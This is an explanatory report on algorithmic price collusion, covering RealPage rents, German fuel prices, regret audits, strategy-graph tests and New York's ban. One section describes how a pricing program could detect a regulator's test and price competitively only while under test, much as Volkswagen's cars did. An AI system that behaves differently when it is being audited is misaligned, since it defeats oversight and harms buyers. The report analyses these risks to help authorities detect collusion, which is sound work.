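| Forecasts better | Charge less and fill more units | Charge more and leave more units empty | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Coordinates rents | Charge more and leave more units empty | Charge more and leave more units empty | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

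Data from a boom don't show whether a price is collusive or competitive. An authority can tell from the last column, unless landlords' costs also happen to be rising where the software is common.

Pooled records make collusion harder to identify, because landlords who know more about one another may set different rents without colluding. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on costs. They calculate every level of cost that could explain the observed rents if landlords cared only about current profit, whatever they knew about each other. Rents that no plausible cost can explain would require threats of future punishment. An authority would still have to decide which costs are plausible.

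### Fuel prices in Germany

German petrol stations have to report their prices, which allowed Assad, Clark and colleagues to compare margins before and after stations switched to pricing software. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, explain that the team inferred which stations had switched by tracking how often each one changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software seems to have become widely available, judging by vendors' publicity.

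A station might buy software because its market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology.

By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. An earlier version of the study covered only pairs of stations. Margins did not change when only one station adopted, but rose by 28% when both did.

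The differences between markets are the best evidence of weaker competition. Software that only forecast demand better should help a station with no local rival as much as any other, but adoption had a much smaller effect on such stations. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The *Science* article on algorithmic collusion listed this asymmetry as behavior that would not be expected of competing firms.

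However, the study cannot establish whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or were simply matching them. A ban on price wars would cover only programs that had learned to punish. The study also cannot establish whether neighbouring stations used the same software vendor, which matters for rules on shared software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the pricing software that fuel stations use.

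### Rents in American cities

Calder-Wang and Kim had better information on adoption. They searched old conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out when each property manager adopted pricing software and which product it chose. They matched this with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all 20 of the largest managers used such software.

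They found signs of both effects in the table. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with software charged less than similar buildings without it and were fuller. In the recovery they charged more and had more vacancies. But buildings also charged more and had more vacancies where more of their neighbours used the same product, which better forecasting alone would not cause. The two main products were RealPage's YieldStar and its rival Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017. The share of neighbours using the other product made no significant difference.

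Rising costs could still have caused this pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose apartments. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3.3% of its tenants. If every building in the data raised its rent by 1%, together they would lose only about 1.3% of their tenants.

These estimates imply what each building's costs must have been if it maximised its own profit, or if it maximised joint profit with other users of its software. Under the right assumption, the implied costs should be unrelated to things that affect only competition, such as the number of similar apartments nearby. Before the merger, the joint-profit assumption fitted better for both software products, with test statistics of 2.67 and 2.93, where anything above 1.96 is significant. For the merged company in 2018 and 2019, the statistic was 1.48, too low to tell which assumption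 fitted better.

The two calculations differ by about $25 a month per apartment in 2019, up from $14 in 2009. The difference would be $53 if all of the merged company's clients had coordinated. Across 4.2 million apartments, $25 a month is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper's figure is $1.5 billion. Coordination adds fairly little because 79% of renters who leave a building in the data choose housing outside the data, and only some of the others move to a building with the same software.

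Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the software, so they say their findings cannot settle whether the outcome was legal. They list ways the software could have reached the same rents without anyone intending it, such as by wrongly estimating from past data that a rent increase drives away fewer tenants than it does.

#### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave a much higher figure. The council, which advises the US president, estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings with RealPage's software $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. It considered this a lower bound because other landlords can also charge more when their competitors do.

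The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) estimates the most profitable markup for landlords who price together through software. It uses two figures from Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft, in which a building that raised its rent by 1% lost 4.79% of its tenants, but lost only 1.93% if all buildings raised their rents by 1% together. The council placed each group of software users between these figures according to its share of the city's apartments, so a group with a quarter of the apartments would lose about 4.1%. The standard formula divides one by this figure to get the most profitable markup as a share of rent, which would be about 25% for the group and 21% for a landlord acting alone.

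RealPage's spokeswoman told Axios, in *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024), that the council's analysis was "riddled with flawed assumptions", chiefly that all property managers set coordinated rents. The objection is fair, because the council assumed coordination based on Calder-Wang and Kim's test, and its own calculation could not have revealed an absence of coordination.

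The competitive benchmark is also uncertain. Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 version lowered the loss for a single building from 4.79% to 3.26%, which raises the competitive markup from 21% to 31% of rent by the same formula. That 10-point increase is more than twice the harm the council estimated, so an authority that used either draft to set a lawful rent could be wrong by more than the overcharge it wanted to prevent.

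#### Full buildings

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, think common software has a small effect, and cite an estimate of about 1.5% of rent from Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft. They attribute this to high occupancy, since US apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026. When a landlord raises its rent and its rivals have no empty units, its tenants have few places to go. Each landlord can therefore charge a lot on its own, and coordination adds little.

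They also argue that shared data can lower rents. A landlord that sees its rivals' vacancies will cut its rent when they have empty units, and a landlord with good forecasts has less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of finding a richer tenant. These results come from a model, and two of the authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

Doane and colleagues contrast the 1.5% with the 28% in German fuel, but the 1.5% is a share of rent and the 28% is a share of the margin. If the margin were 10% of the pump price, a 28% rise in the margin would raise the pump price by less than 3%. Their point about full buildings is stronger, because it means an authority could find very high rents in a city with almost no collusion.

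#### Before and after a ban

Cities that ban rent-setting software might seem to offer a simpler test. Since 14 October 2024, San Francisco has prohibited rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, according to the city's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) pointed out that rents there had since risen 16.9% in a year, and 7.3% in New York City, where state law restricts such software.

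These figures provide almost no evidence about the bans' effects. Suppose a quarter of a city's apartments used the software and a ban removed the whole 4% that the White House economists attributed to coordination. The average rent would fall by 1%, which nobody could detect in a market moving by 17%. A useful study would compare buildings that had used the software with similar ones that had not.

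No evaluation of a local ban seems to have existed when Montgomery County, Maryland, considered one in April 2026. The county Office of Legislative Oversight's *Economic Impact Statement* (2026) found none and called the likely effect of the county's proposed ban indeterminate. It relied on Calder-Wang and Kim's work and on a 2025 paper by Majidzadeh and colleagues, who also found higher rents in buildings that used RealPage's software. Neither team found consistent evidence that rents rose further when RealPage bought LRO, but Calder-Wang and Kim point out that the two products kept separate databases after the sale.

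### What an authority could repeat

The economists relied on conditions that an authority investigating one market rarely has. German petrol stations publish their prices, and the wholesale cost of fuel is easy to follow. The stations also adopted software at different times, and some have no local rival to collude with. The rent study compared 203 local markets over 11 years. If the only two hotels in a town bought software in the same month, an investigator could compare prices before and after, but a new conference centre might have caused the whole increase.

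An authority can order sellers to hand over information that the economists had to infer, such as the date they adopted the software, its settings and their invoices. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a positive result from their test could justify opening an investigation, or count as one of the plus factors that US courts look for when evidence of an agreement is indirect. Their evidence also suits British market investigations and Germany's section 32f, since neither requires proof that a particular firm broke the law. The evidence is much weaker against a single landlord, who could have set competitive rents even if the average user of the software did not.

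Comparing price levels will also miss some coordination, since Xu and colleagues describe profitable schemes in which each seller's prices look competitive by design.

### When the seller's cost is unknown

The regret audit needs no comparison between markets, but it passes any seller whose prices make sense at some plausible cost.

Hartline and colleagues showed in 2025 that a colluding program can pass an audit if the auditor allows for a cost above the seller's true one. In their simulation with Q-learning programs, seller 1's estimated regret at its true cost of 0.1 was twice the example threshold of 0.006. When the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003 and seller 1 passed, although its program had used the true cost throughout.

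If prices can take any value, then when seller 1 charges 0.60 and seller 2 charges 0.65, seller 1 gives up a profit of (0.26 − c)²/4 per arriving buyer, where c is the cost the auditor assumes.

| Assumed cost | Seller 1's best price | Profit given up by charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | 0.52 | 0.0065 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.0031 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.0009 |
| 0.26 | 0.60 | 0 |

Hartline and colleagues propose that the regulator first study the market, under the rule of reason, to narrow the range of costs. In this example, the study would have to be very accurate, because allowing a cost of 0.15 halves the evidence against seller 1, and allowing 0.20 removes most of it. A shop that resells goods has invoices that might establish its cost. A hotel would have to decide how much of its staff and building to count as the cost of one more guest, and it could defend a wide range of answers.

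Hartline points out that the audit also cannot distinguish a seller that deliberately leads prices up from one that does not know its best price. Suppose seller 2 holds its price at 0.57, above its best price of about 0.55, because it expects seller 1 to respond by charging slightly more. It gives up only about 0.0004 per buyer. A seller that charged 0.57 because it had misjudged demand would leave identical records. A regulator strict enough to fail seller 2 would also fail almost every seller that was still learning its market.

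### Testing how a program would respond

An auditor who doubts the cost figures can examine the program. Harrington suggested running it on chosen prices, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn's *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) tests a version that requires no knowledge of costs, demand or the competitive price. The authority freezes both sellers' programs and determines what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. It then draws a map with a point for each pair and an arrow from each point to the pair that would come next.

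With three possible prices there are nine points. If both programs always charge the lowest price, all nine arrows lead straight to the point where both prices are low. If the programs collude at the highest price, a price cut makes both charge the lowest price for one round before they return to the highest. Seven arrows lead to the price-war point, and the other two, from the price-war point and the collusive point, lead to the collusive point. The collusive map has a bottleneck because every route back to the high price runs through the price war.

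Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Calvano's programs with 15 possible prices, so each map had 225 points. They varied how much the programs valued future profits, so that some pairs competed and others colluded. They then compared each map with the pair's profit gain, Calvano's measure of collusion. Profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck, −0.67 with the number of arrows leading straight to the final prices, and 0.57 with the average number of steps needed to reach those prices.

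A correlation of 0.67 means the bottleneck accounts for about 45% of the variation in profit, but it doesn't give an error rate. Eschenbaum and Meylahn set no cutoff above which a pair counts as colluding, so nobody can yet say how often the test would flag competing sellers or miss colluding ones.

Their results suggest it would do both. When they paired programs that had trained with different partners, collusion broke down and the average profit gain fell to 14%. Yet the busiest point on the map still carried 89 of a possible 224 routes on average, which means many of these pairs kept a large bottleneck while competing. The test also misses programs that punish a price cut forever, because those never return to the high price. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive on the map contained a hidden collusive price of this kind, though learning programs rarely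 ended up in those equilibria.

The test would probably also clear the matching rule that took both sellers to 0.61. If seller 2 copies seller 1's last price and seller 1 always charges the same amount, only 16 of the 224 routes pass through the busiest point on a map with 15 prices. Buyers would pay the higher price even though the map showed no price war.

Larger markets are harder to map. A third seller would raise the number of points from 225 to 3,375, and if the programs also remembered one more round, the number would exceed 11 million. Programs that keep learning change their maps as they go, and programs that set prices partly at random can have several arrows leaving the same point. The authority would also have to verify that the programs it tested are the ones setting prices.

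## How firms could evade each rule, and what enforcement takes

A firm that knows how an authority will test its software can prepare for the test. Hartline and colleagues raised this worry about pricing programs, citing Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years while exceeding the limits on the road.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. US rules limited nitrogen oxides to 0.07 grams a mile. Laboratories tested new models with the drive wheels on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully when these matched the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to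 40 times the limit.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published a study that used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It also sent out a software update that it called an improvement but that helped the cars recognise the test more accurately. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian regulators that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory. The company admitted it two weeks later. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

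The emissions limit regulated results, and it failed because regulators measured emissions only in the laboratory. US law also banned software that weakens pollution controls outside the test. That ban gave prosecutors a clear offence once they knew the facts, but regulators discovered the software through suspicious road measurements and an insider who explained them, not by inspecting the software itself.

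A pricing program might detect a test more easily than a car can. Hartline and colleagues describe a possible rule under which every seller uploads its program to a cloud service, or takes it to the regulator's office, for a standard set of tests. Because the program would receive no real orders during the tests, it could price competitively until real orders arrived. Hartline and colleagues' own audit uses records from live trading, which is closer to a road test, but the seller supplies those records, whereas the West Virginia researchers used their own instruments.

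### What an authority would have to see

| Rule | What the authority must see | Who holds it | How a firm could comply on paper and keep prices high | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on shared data | Every data feed the software uses, and the age of its training records | The vendor | Infer rivals' private figures from public listings, or have clients type them in | A recommendation that moves when only a rival's private records change |
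| Limits on learning algorithms | The program that sets prices now, and how the firm trained it | The seller or its vendor | Train a program elsewhere and install the result as a fixed rule | Old versions of the program, and training records |
| Action on prices | What buyers pay, sellers' costs and demand | Buyers know the prices, sellers know the costs | Overstate costs, or move part of the price into fees | Invoices, buyers' payments, and prices at similar sellers without the software |
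| Regret audit | A log of prices, their probabilities and sales | The seller or its vendor | Overstate costs, or keep useful information out of the software | Invoices, buyers' receipts, and internal documents showing what the seller knew |

Finally, a seller can pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to a lower price, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a landlord may know that a large local employer is about to close. If the landlord doesn't enter this into its pricing software, its prices can look like the best response to the information in the records.

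### One vendor under all four rules

Suppose a vendor supplies every landlord in a district. Each apartment costs $400 a month to run, and each landlord's number of tenants is

200 − 0.1 × (its own rent) + 0.05 × (its rivals' average rent).

This is the earlier rental example, averaged over the busy and quiet neighbourhoods. Competing landlords charge $1,600 and have 120 tenants each.

The vendor used to pool its clients' private records. It now accepts limits like RealPage's, so it scrapes listing websites every night, and the only private records it uses to train its models are more than a year old. It can still infer current rents from the listings. If an apartment advertised at $1,650 disappears after four days, a tenant probably took it at about that rent. But the vendor no longer has current data on renewals or private discounts. If a landlord gives one free month on a 12-month lease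 at $1,650, it collects about $1,512 a month, and the software would overestimate what tenants there will pay.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that commented on the RealPage settlement, expects public sources to fill much of the gap. The Census Bureau publishes vacancy and construction figures, and the listings company Zillow publishes monthly local rents. The institute suspects that RealPage accepted the training limits because it knew a way around them, but its only evidence is that such data are available.

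The institute also describes how a vendor could raise rents without any private data. The software recommends 20% more to everyone ($1,920 in the example), and landlords who expect their rivals to get the same advice raise their rents by 10%, to $1,760. Each landlord then has 112 tenants and earns $8,320 a month more than under competition. No landlord has accepted a recommendation, so a monitor who counted acceptances would see only independent decisions. The institute therefore suggests measuring the gap between recommended and actual rents.

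The institute overstates the case when it says landlords could make this increase "safely". A landlord that charged $1,640 while the others charged $1,760 would earn $1,440 more a month, and RealPage may no longer punish clients who don't follow its advice. But the gain is less than 1% of the landlord's profit, and some landlords might not look for it.

The four rules treat this vendor differently.

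**Limits on shared data.** An inspector would find that the vendor had complied in practice as well as on paper. If it had secretly kept using private records, the inspector could detect this by running the same night's recommendations twice and changing only one rival's private records between runs. Any difference in the recommendations would reveal a breach, and the inspector would not need to know the competitive rent. Falsifying lease records would achieve little. The Justice Department ties a lease's status to its recorded end date, but RealPage may treat any lease record as inactive after 16 months, so a false end date could let it use a record at most four months early.

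Competitors' data that a landlord types into the software could matter more. The Justice Department says the ban on passing on private data covers these entries too. The American Antitrust Institute reads the judgment as still letting the software use them, so a landlord who had collected competitors' plans could enter them.

**Limits on learning algorithms.** The vendor's forecasting model learns from data, but the 20% is a fixed rule. The software doesn't experiment with rents or punish anyone for cutting them, so it would comply with bans on trial-and-error learning and price wars. A vendor whose program did learn by trial and error could train it in a simulation and then install the resulting table of prices.

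**Action on prices.** The authority has to know that $1,600 is the competitive rent. If it accepted a cost of $640 an apartment instead of $400, it would treat $1,760 as competitive. Landlords could also advertise $1,600 and add $160 a month in compulsory fees. An authority that collected only advertised rents would miss this increase, so it would need data on what tenants pay.

**The regret audit.** At $1,760 each landlord has a regret of $1,440 a month, which also falls to zero if the landlord claims a cost of $640. But the audit may need millions of offers, and a landlord with 112 tenants signs only about 112 leases a year. Since the seller has to prove its regret is low, every landlord in the district would fail whatever cost it claimed, even if it competed.

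Existing law might still apply to the vendor. The American Antitrust Institute argues that competitors' use of common pricing rules can be illegal even without shared data. Plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement to use those rules, and the Las Vegas hotel guests gave up trying to prove one.

### Traders' source code and Regulation AT

Several of these checks require access to the program. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, tried to obtain such access from a whole industry after automated trading caused two alarming episodes. In May 2010 US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and in August 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

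In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required covered firms to register, test their programs, and keep their source code and every change to it in a repository. CFTC and Justice Department staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena. Traders objected that the code was their most valuable property and that the government might not keep it safe. Earlier that year the federal personnel office had disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people.

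A year later, the CFTC revised its proposal so that staff would have needed either a subpoena or a special demand approved by the commissioners to obtain traders' code. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had voted for the original proposal despite criticising its access to code, voted against this version. He became chairman in 2017, and the proposal stalled. In June 2020, under his successor, the CFTC withdrew it and proposed three general principles instead, which it adopted that December. They apply to exchanges and do not cover traders' code. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, put risk controls on all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC promptly about serious disruptions.

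A general duty to open pricing code would probably meet the same resistance from a much larger group of firms. Most markets also have no exchange that could take over the work. The Justice Department has obtained access to code in rental housing, but from firms it had already sued, including RealPage and the landlord Pinnacle. Pinnacle agreed to let the department inspect the code of Pinnacle's own pricing product and plain-language descriptions of the steps, according to the department's September 2026 statement on the settlement. An industry can fight a rule more easily than one defendant can refuse a settlement, but a settlement binds only that defendant.

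### Prices from a general-purpose model

A property manager could paste ten listings into a chatbot and ask what to charge for a two-bedroom apartment. The manager would not have bought any pricing software, and the chatbot's developer might not know that anyone used it to set rents. A register of pricing algorithms would have no obvious entry for this case, because the chatbot is a general-purpose tool that the manager also uses to write emails.

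The Justice Department's proposed settlement with Willow Bridge defines a pricing product as any software or service that generates or recommends rents, but excludes general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel. A chatbot that recommends a rent seems to qualify. Willow Bridge would then have to give 30 days' notice before using it and obtain a certificate from the developer that the model had not trained on other owners' private data, or that it met the RealPage terms. A developer that had trained a model on much of the internet could hardly sign that certificate. The settlement may therefore bar Willow Bridge from pricing with a chatbot, but a manager could still consult one on a phone and type the answer into Excel.

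Limits on learning algorithms would work less well, because the landlord did not train any algorithm. Action on prices would work as before, since it depends only on what tenants pay. The regret audit would have less evidence, because a chatbot usually gives one price without the probabilities of the others, and an auditor would have to estimate them from past prices. That method assumes that the seller's pricing changes slowly, but an update to the model could change it overnight.

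An investigator would mainly want a record of the firm's conversation with the language model. A couple of sentences of instructions can change a model's prices about as much as switching models, and a manager who asks how to avoid a price war has left written evidence like the T-Mobile email. Asking the same question again later is a poor substitute, because the answers vary and developers retire old models. A logging rule would therefore have to cover the instructions, the answer and the model's version.

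### Monitors, logs and insiders

The RealPage monitor's three-year term starts when the Justice Department approves a work plan, so it may end later than the judgment's date suggests. The monitor reports to the department once a year. By early December 2026, neither the department nor the press seemed to have named the monitor, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the arrangement works.

The American Antitrust Institute asked the department to appoint someone with the necessary expertise and to clarify the text. The ban on runtime data distinguishes a "subject property" from other owners' buildings. If that term means only the building whose rent the software is calculating, the ban covers every other owner's private data. If it means every building that uses the software, the ban covers only data from landlords who are not clients, and the nightly pooling could continue. The institute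 thinks the narrower meaning is more likely, and the department's own explanation supports it. But the institute points to the department's 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster. Ten years later, the department went back to court to clarify terms it had considered unambiguous.

The Justice Department answered eight public comments on the RealPage settlement and stood by it (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). It told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026).

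The Pinnacle settlement relies more on paperwork. If Pinnacle uses outside pricing software, it can avoid a monitor by getting a certificate from the vendor, unless a court finds that Pinnacle has broken the terms. Employees who handle rents must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have not used rivals' private data to set them. This costs the government little, but the vendor certifies its own product. A false certificate is risky to sign, but the scraping vendor could sign an honest one that contains no information about rents.

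Logs help only if firms can't tamper with them. In 2015, as investigators closed in, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its Audi brand deleted thousands of documents. A pricing vendor could send the authority a daily fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The vendor would keep its data private, and the authority could later check that nobody had edited the logs. The fingerprint can't show that the entries were accurate when recorded, so an auditor would still compare some of them with tenants' payments.

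Insiders can supply evidence that logs lack. In a comment included in the Justice Department's *The DMP Comments* (2026), a former employee of a large apartment company described sending federal agencies disclosures that touched on rent pricing, starting in 2021. The department sued RealPage in August 2024, but the comment does not establish that the disclosures led to the case. Since 2025 the department has offered rewards of up to 30% of the fine for tips about antitrust crimes. Tacit collusion is not a crime, so a tip about it would not earn a reward.

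Insiders are most useful when a firm is hiding something, such as a secret data feed or a second set of cost figures. The scraping vendor's staff would have no secret to report, and neither would Harrington's two booksellers, who did not know that their programs were colluding.

### Which rule is cheapest to evade, and which to check

Limits on learning algorithms are the easiest to evade. A seller can replace a banned program with a fixed rule, a price-matching tool or a chatbot, and may lose no profit. Limits on shared data are a little harder for a vendor to get around, because the public listings it could use instead omit renewals and private discounts. Landlords and hotels can easily evade action on prices because their costs are open to argument, but a gas plant would find it hard because its fuel has a published price. For an online shop with heavy traffic and supplier invoices, the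 regret audit is probably the hardest rule to evade, but few other sellers could produce enough data to take part.

Limits on shared data are the easiest to check. The authority can examine one vendor on behalf of thousands of buildings, and the test with altered records gives a clear result without any estimate of costs or demand. But the test covers only the data, and tenants of the scraping vendor's clients would still pay $1,760. The American Antitrust Institute therefore wants the Justice Department to keep tracking rents in the markets named in its complaint. The department has a reason to do so, because for five years after the judgment is entered it may seek further relief if it decides the terms have not fully remedied the harm.

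## What each rule costs in useful technology, and its limits under free-speech law

Even when authorities can easily check compliance with a rule, it may do harm if it takes away software that fills empty rooms or lowers prices. The amount of harm depends on what the software does for buyers as well as sellers.

### Who gains from pricing software

Pricing software is most useful where unsold stock goes to waste, as it does in hotels, airlines and apartment buildings. Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments, each costing $400 a month to run when occupied, and the number of households that want one is

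260 − 0.1 × rent.

The building is exactly full at a rent of $1,600. In a slump, 20 fewer households want an apartment at any given rent, and in a boom 20 more do. A landlord who is slow to notice the change keeps charging $1,600, while software that detects it at once charges the most profitable rent.

| | Rent without software | Rent with software | Landlord's monthly gain | Tenants' monthly gain |
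|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | $1,600 | $1,400 | $4,000 | $18,000 |
| Boom | $1,600 | $1,800 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

In the slump, the software fills 20 apartments that would have stood empty, and the other 80 tenants each pay $200 less. In the boom, tenants together pay $20,000 more but are only $10,000 worse off. This is because 120 households would want the 100 apartments at $1,600, and if the landlord chose among them at random, some apartments would go to people who valued them less than the people turned away.

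These gains depend on the building filling up. In the earlier example with a busy and a quiet neighbourhood, no landlord ever ran out of apartments, and forecasting software earned each landlord an extra $8,000 a month while costing its tenants $10,000.

Rents in Calder-Wang and Kim's study moved in the same directions as those in the table, though some of the increase during the recovery looked like coordination.

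Airbnb offers better evidence on small sellers, who could not afford a pricing analyst. In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021), Zhang, Mehta and colleagues studied hosts who let the site's free pricing tool set their rates. Their average nightly rate fell 5.7% and their average daily revenue rose 8.6%, which implies they filled about 15% more nights. Before Airbnb introduced the tool, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties. Among hosts who adopted it, that gap shrank 71.3%. But Black hosts were less likely to adopt it, so the gap across all hosts grew.

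Airbnb supplies a pricing tool to competing hosts and holds all their booking records, and in this case prices fell. It takes a percentage of each booking and bears none of a host's cleaning costs, so it has its own reasons to prefer full calendars. A law aimed at any shared pricing vendor would cover Airbnb's tool as well as RealPage's.

Buyers gained in a ride-hailing market too. Juan Camilo Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* used Uber's data from Houston to compare surge pricing, which responds to demand, with uniform pricing. Under surge pricing, riders gained the equivalent of about 3.6% of gross revenue, while drivers lost about 1% and Uber about 0.5%. However, Uber sets these prices itself, so the study does not bear on collusion between sellers. Petrol does not spoil overnight, so petrol stations have less waste to prevent. In Germany, the measured effect of pricing software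 at these stations was a higher margin.

### What the rules would take away

Of the rules on learning methods, limits on using rivals' private records seem to do the least harm to useful technology. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), RealPage told a New York court that its current software recommends rents from a building's own records and public rents, and uses other owners' private data only as the federal settlement permits. The company still described the product as "procompetitive" and expected to lose significant business if New York banned it. RealPage had an interest in praising its product, but it apparently still had one it could sell under those limits.

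New York's law goes further than the settlement. It covers software that recommends rents from several owners' data, whether that data is public or private. HGAR's *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools*, a guide from a real estate trade group, takes the narrower view that a tool using one owner's records and public listings will generally fall outside the law. The law's wording gives that view little support. RealPage's brief also cites a sponsor's concession in the state Assembly that small landlords who ask ChatGPT about rents "may fit the profile of price fixing". The landlord with 100 apartments whose software reads listings every night could lawfully use it under the RealPage judgment but would take a legal risk in New York.

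Supporters of broad bans reply that the shared tool is itself the problem. When New Jersey passed its own ban in July 2026, its governor, Mikie Sherrill, said such tools "put competing landlords on the same team against renters", according to The Jersey Vindicator's *New Jersey bans AI-powered rent-setting software used by landlords* (2026). Supporters can also point to the vendor in the previous section that switched to scraping public listings and kept rents high. New York's law protects some innocent users because it punishes only landlords who act knowingly or with reckless disregard. Wider method rules would restrict more useful technology. For example, a ban on using rivals' prices would remove information that can help sellers reach the competitive price sooner.

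Outcome rules don't restrict the software, but they make liability harder to predict. A landlord who doesn't use the software is sure to avoid New York's penalties. Under Kaplow's approach, liability would depend partly on what rivals charged and on what a court later decided was the competitive rent. In the boom above, a court that mistook the $200 increase for collusion might award $60,000 for each month, three times the $20,000 the increase brought in. A landlord who thought this more than one-third likely would do better keeping the rent at $1,600.

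That is a very high error rate, and Kaplow would set the burden of proof to keep errors well below it. But a landlord pays its lawyers even when it wins, and a small one might drop the software to avoid a lawsuit. Its tenants would then lose the $18,000 a month that they gain from it in a slump. The regret audit is more predictable because a seller with enough sales can calculate its own regret before the regulator does.

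The table applies Hartline's four requirements for a good rule to the main proposals.

| Rule | Lets sellers use information and optimise | A seller can comply whatever its rivals do | Compliance takes little computing | Authority can work without the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on agreements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Limits on rivals' private data | Except those data | Yes | Yes | No, it must test the software |
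| New York's ban on using recommendations | Not through software that uses other owners' figures | Yes | Yes | Only if other evidence shows what data the software uses |
| Ban on programs that start price wars | Mostly | Uncertain, since responses depend on which rivals a program learned against | No, it takes repeated testing | No |
| Penalties for coordinated prices | Yes | Only if courts recognise competitive prices | Yes | Yes |
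| Regret audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The audit meets Hartline's requirements best, as expected, since he drew them up to explain it. His third requirement covers computing but not the amount of data a seller needs, which is the audit's main weakness. The requirements also leave out the harm a rule would prevent. The ban on agreements, for example, meets them well but would not cover Harrington's two booksellers.

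### RealPage v. James

New York amended its antitrust statute in October 2025 through S.7882, which Multifamily Dive (2026) described as the first statewide ban of its kind. RealPage sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, in November, and the law took effect on 15 December. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $100,000 and up to four years in prison. The software in the example earns its landlord an average of $12,000 a month if slumps and booms are equally common, so the maximum corporate fine would equal nearly seven years of gains.

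RealPage argued that the law violates the First Amendment. It relied heavily on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on selling and using doctors' prescription records for drug marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and RealPage said that a recommended rent is also information, as well as advice.

RealPage then argued that New York had singled out this advice for its content. The law exempts software that sets rent limits under rent stabilisation and affordable housing programmes, and it lets tenants use a chatbot to negotiate rent but bars landlords from using one to set it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech by its content, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. RealPage said New York could not show this, because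 the state could have targeted actual collusion or enforced existing antitrust law.

The brief also challenged the state's evidence. A sponsor conceded that no one in New York had been proven guilty of using software to collude, and RealPage said the attorney general had investigated its software and dropped the matter. RealPage also said that only a very small fraction of New York apartments use its software, which makes collusion less plausible but also means few landlords would lose the product under a ban.

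James asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026. Her office said landlords had relied on algorithms that could let them charge far more than a competitive market would allow. She accused RealPage of trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, according to *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* (May, 2026).

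On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni granted a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a case continues. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026), she blocked the provision making it unlawful for landlords to set rents on the recommendations of software with a "coordinating function". That description matches subdivision 3 of the New York State statute *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*. Subdivision 2 forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing such software, and Devlin does not mention any order against it.

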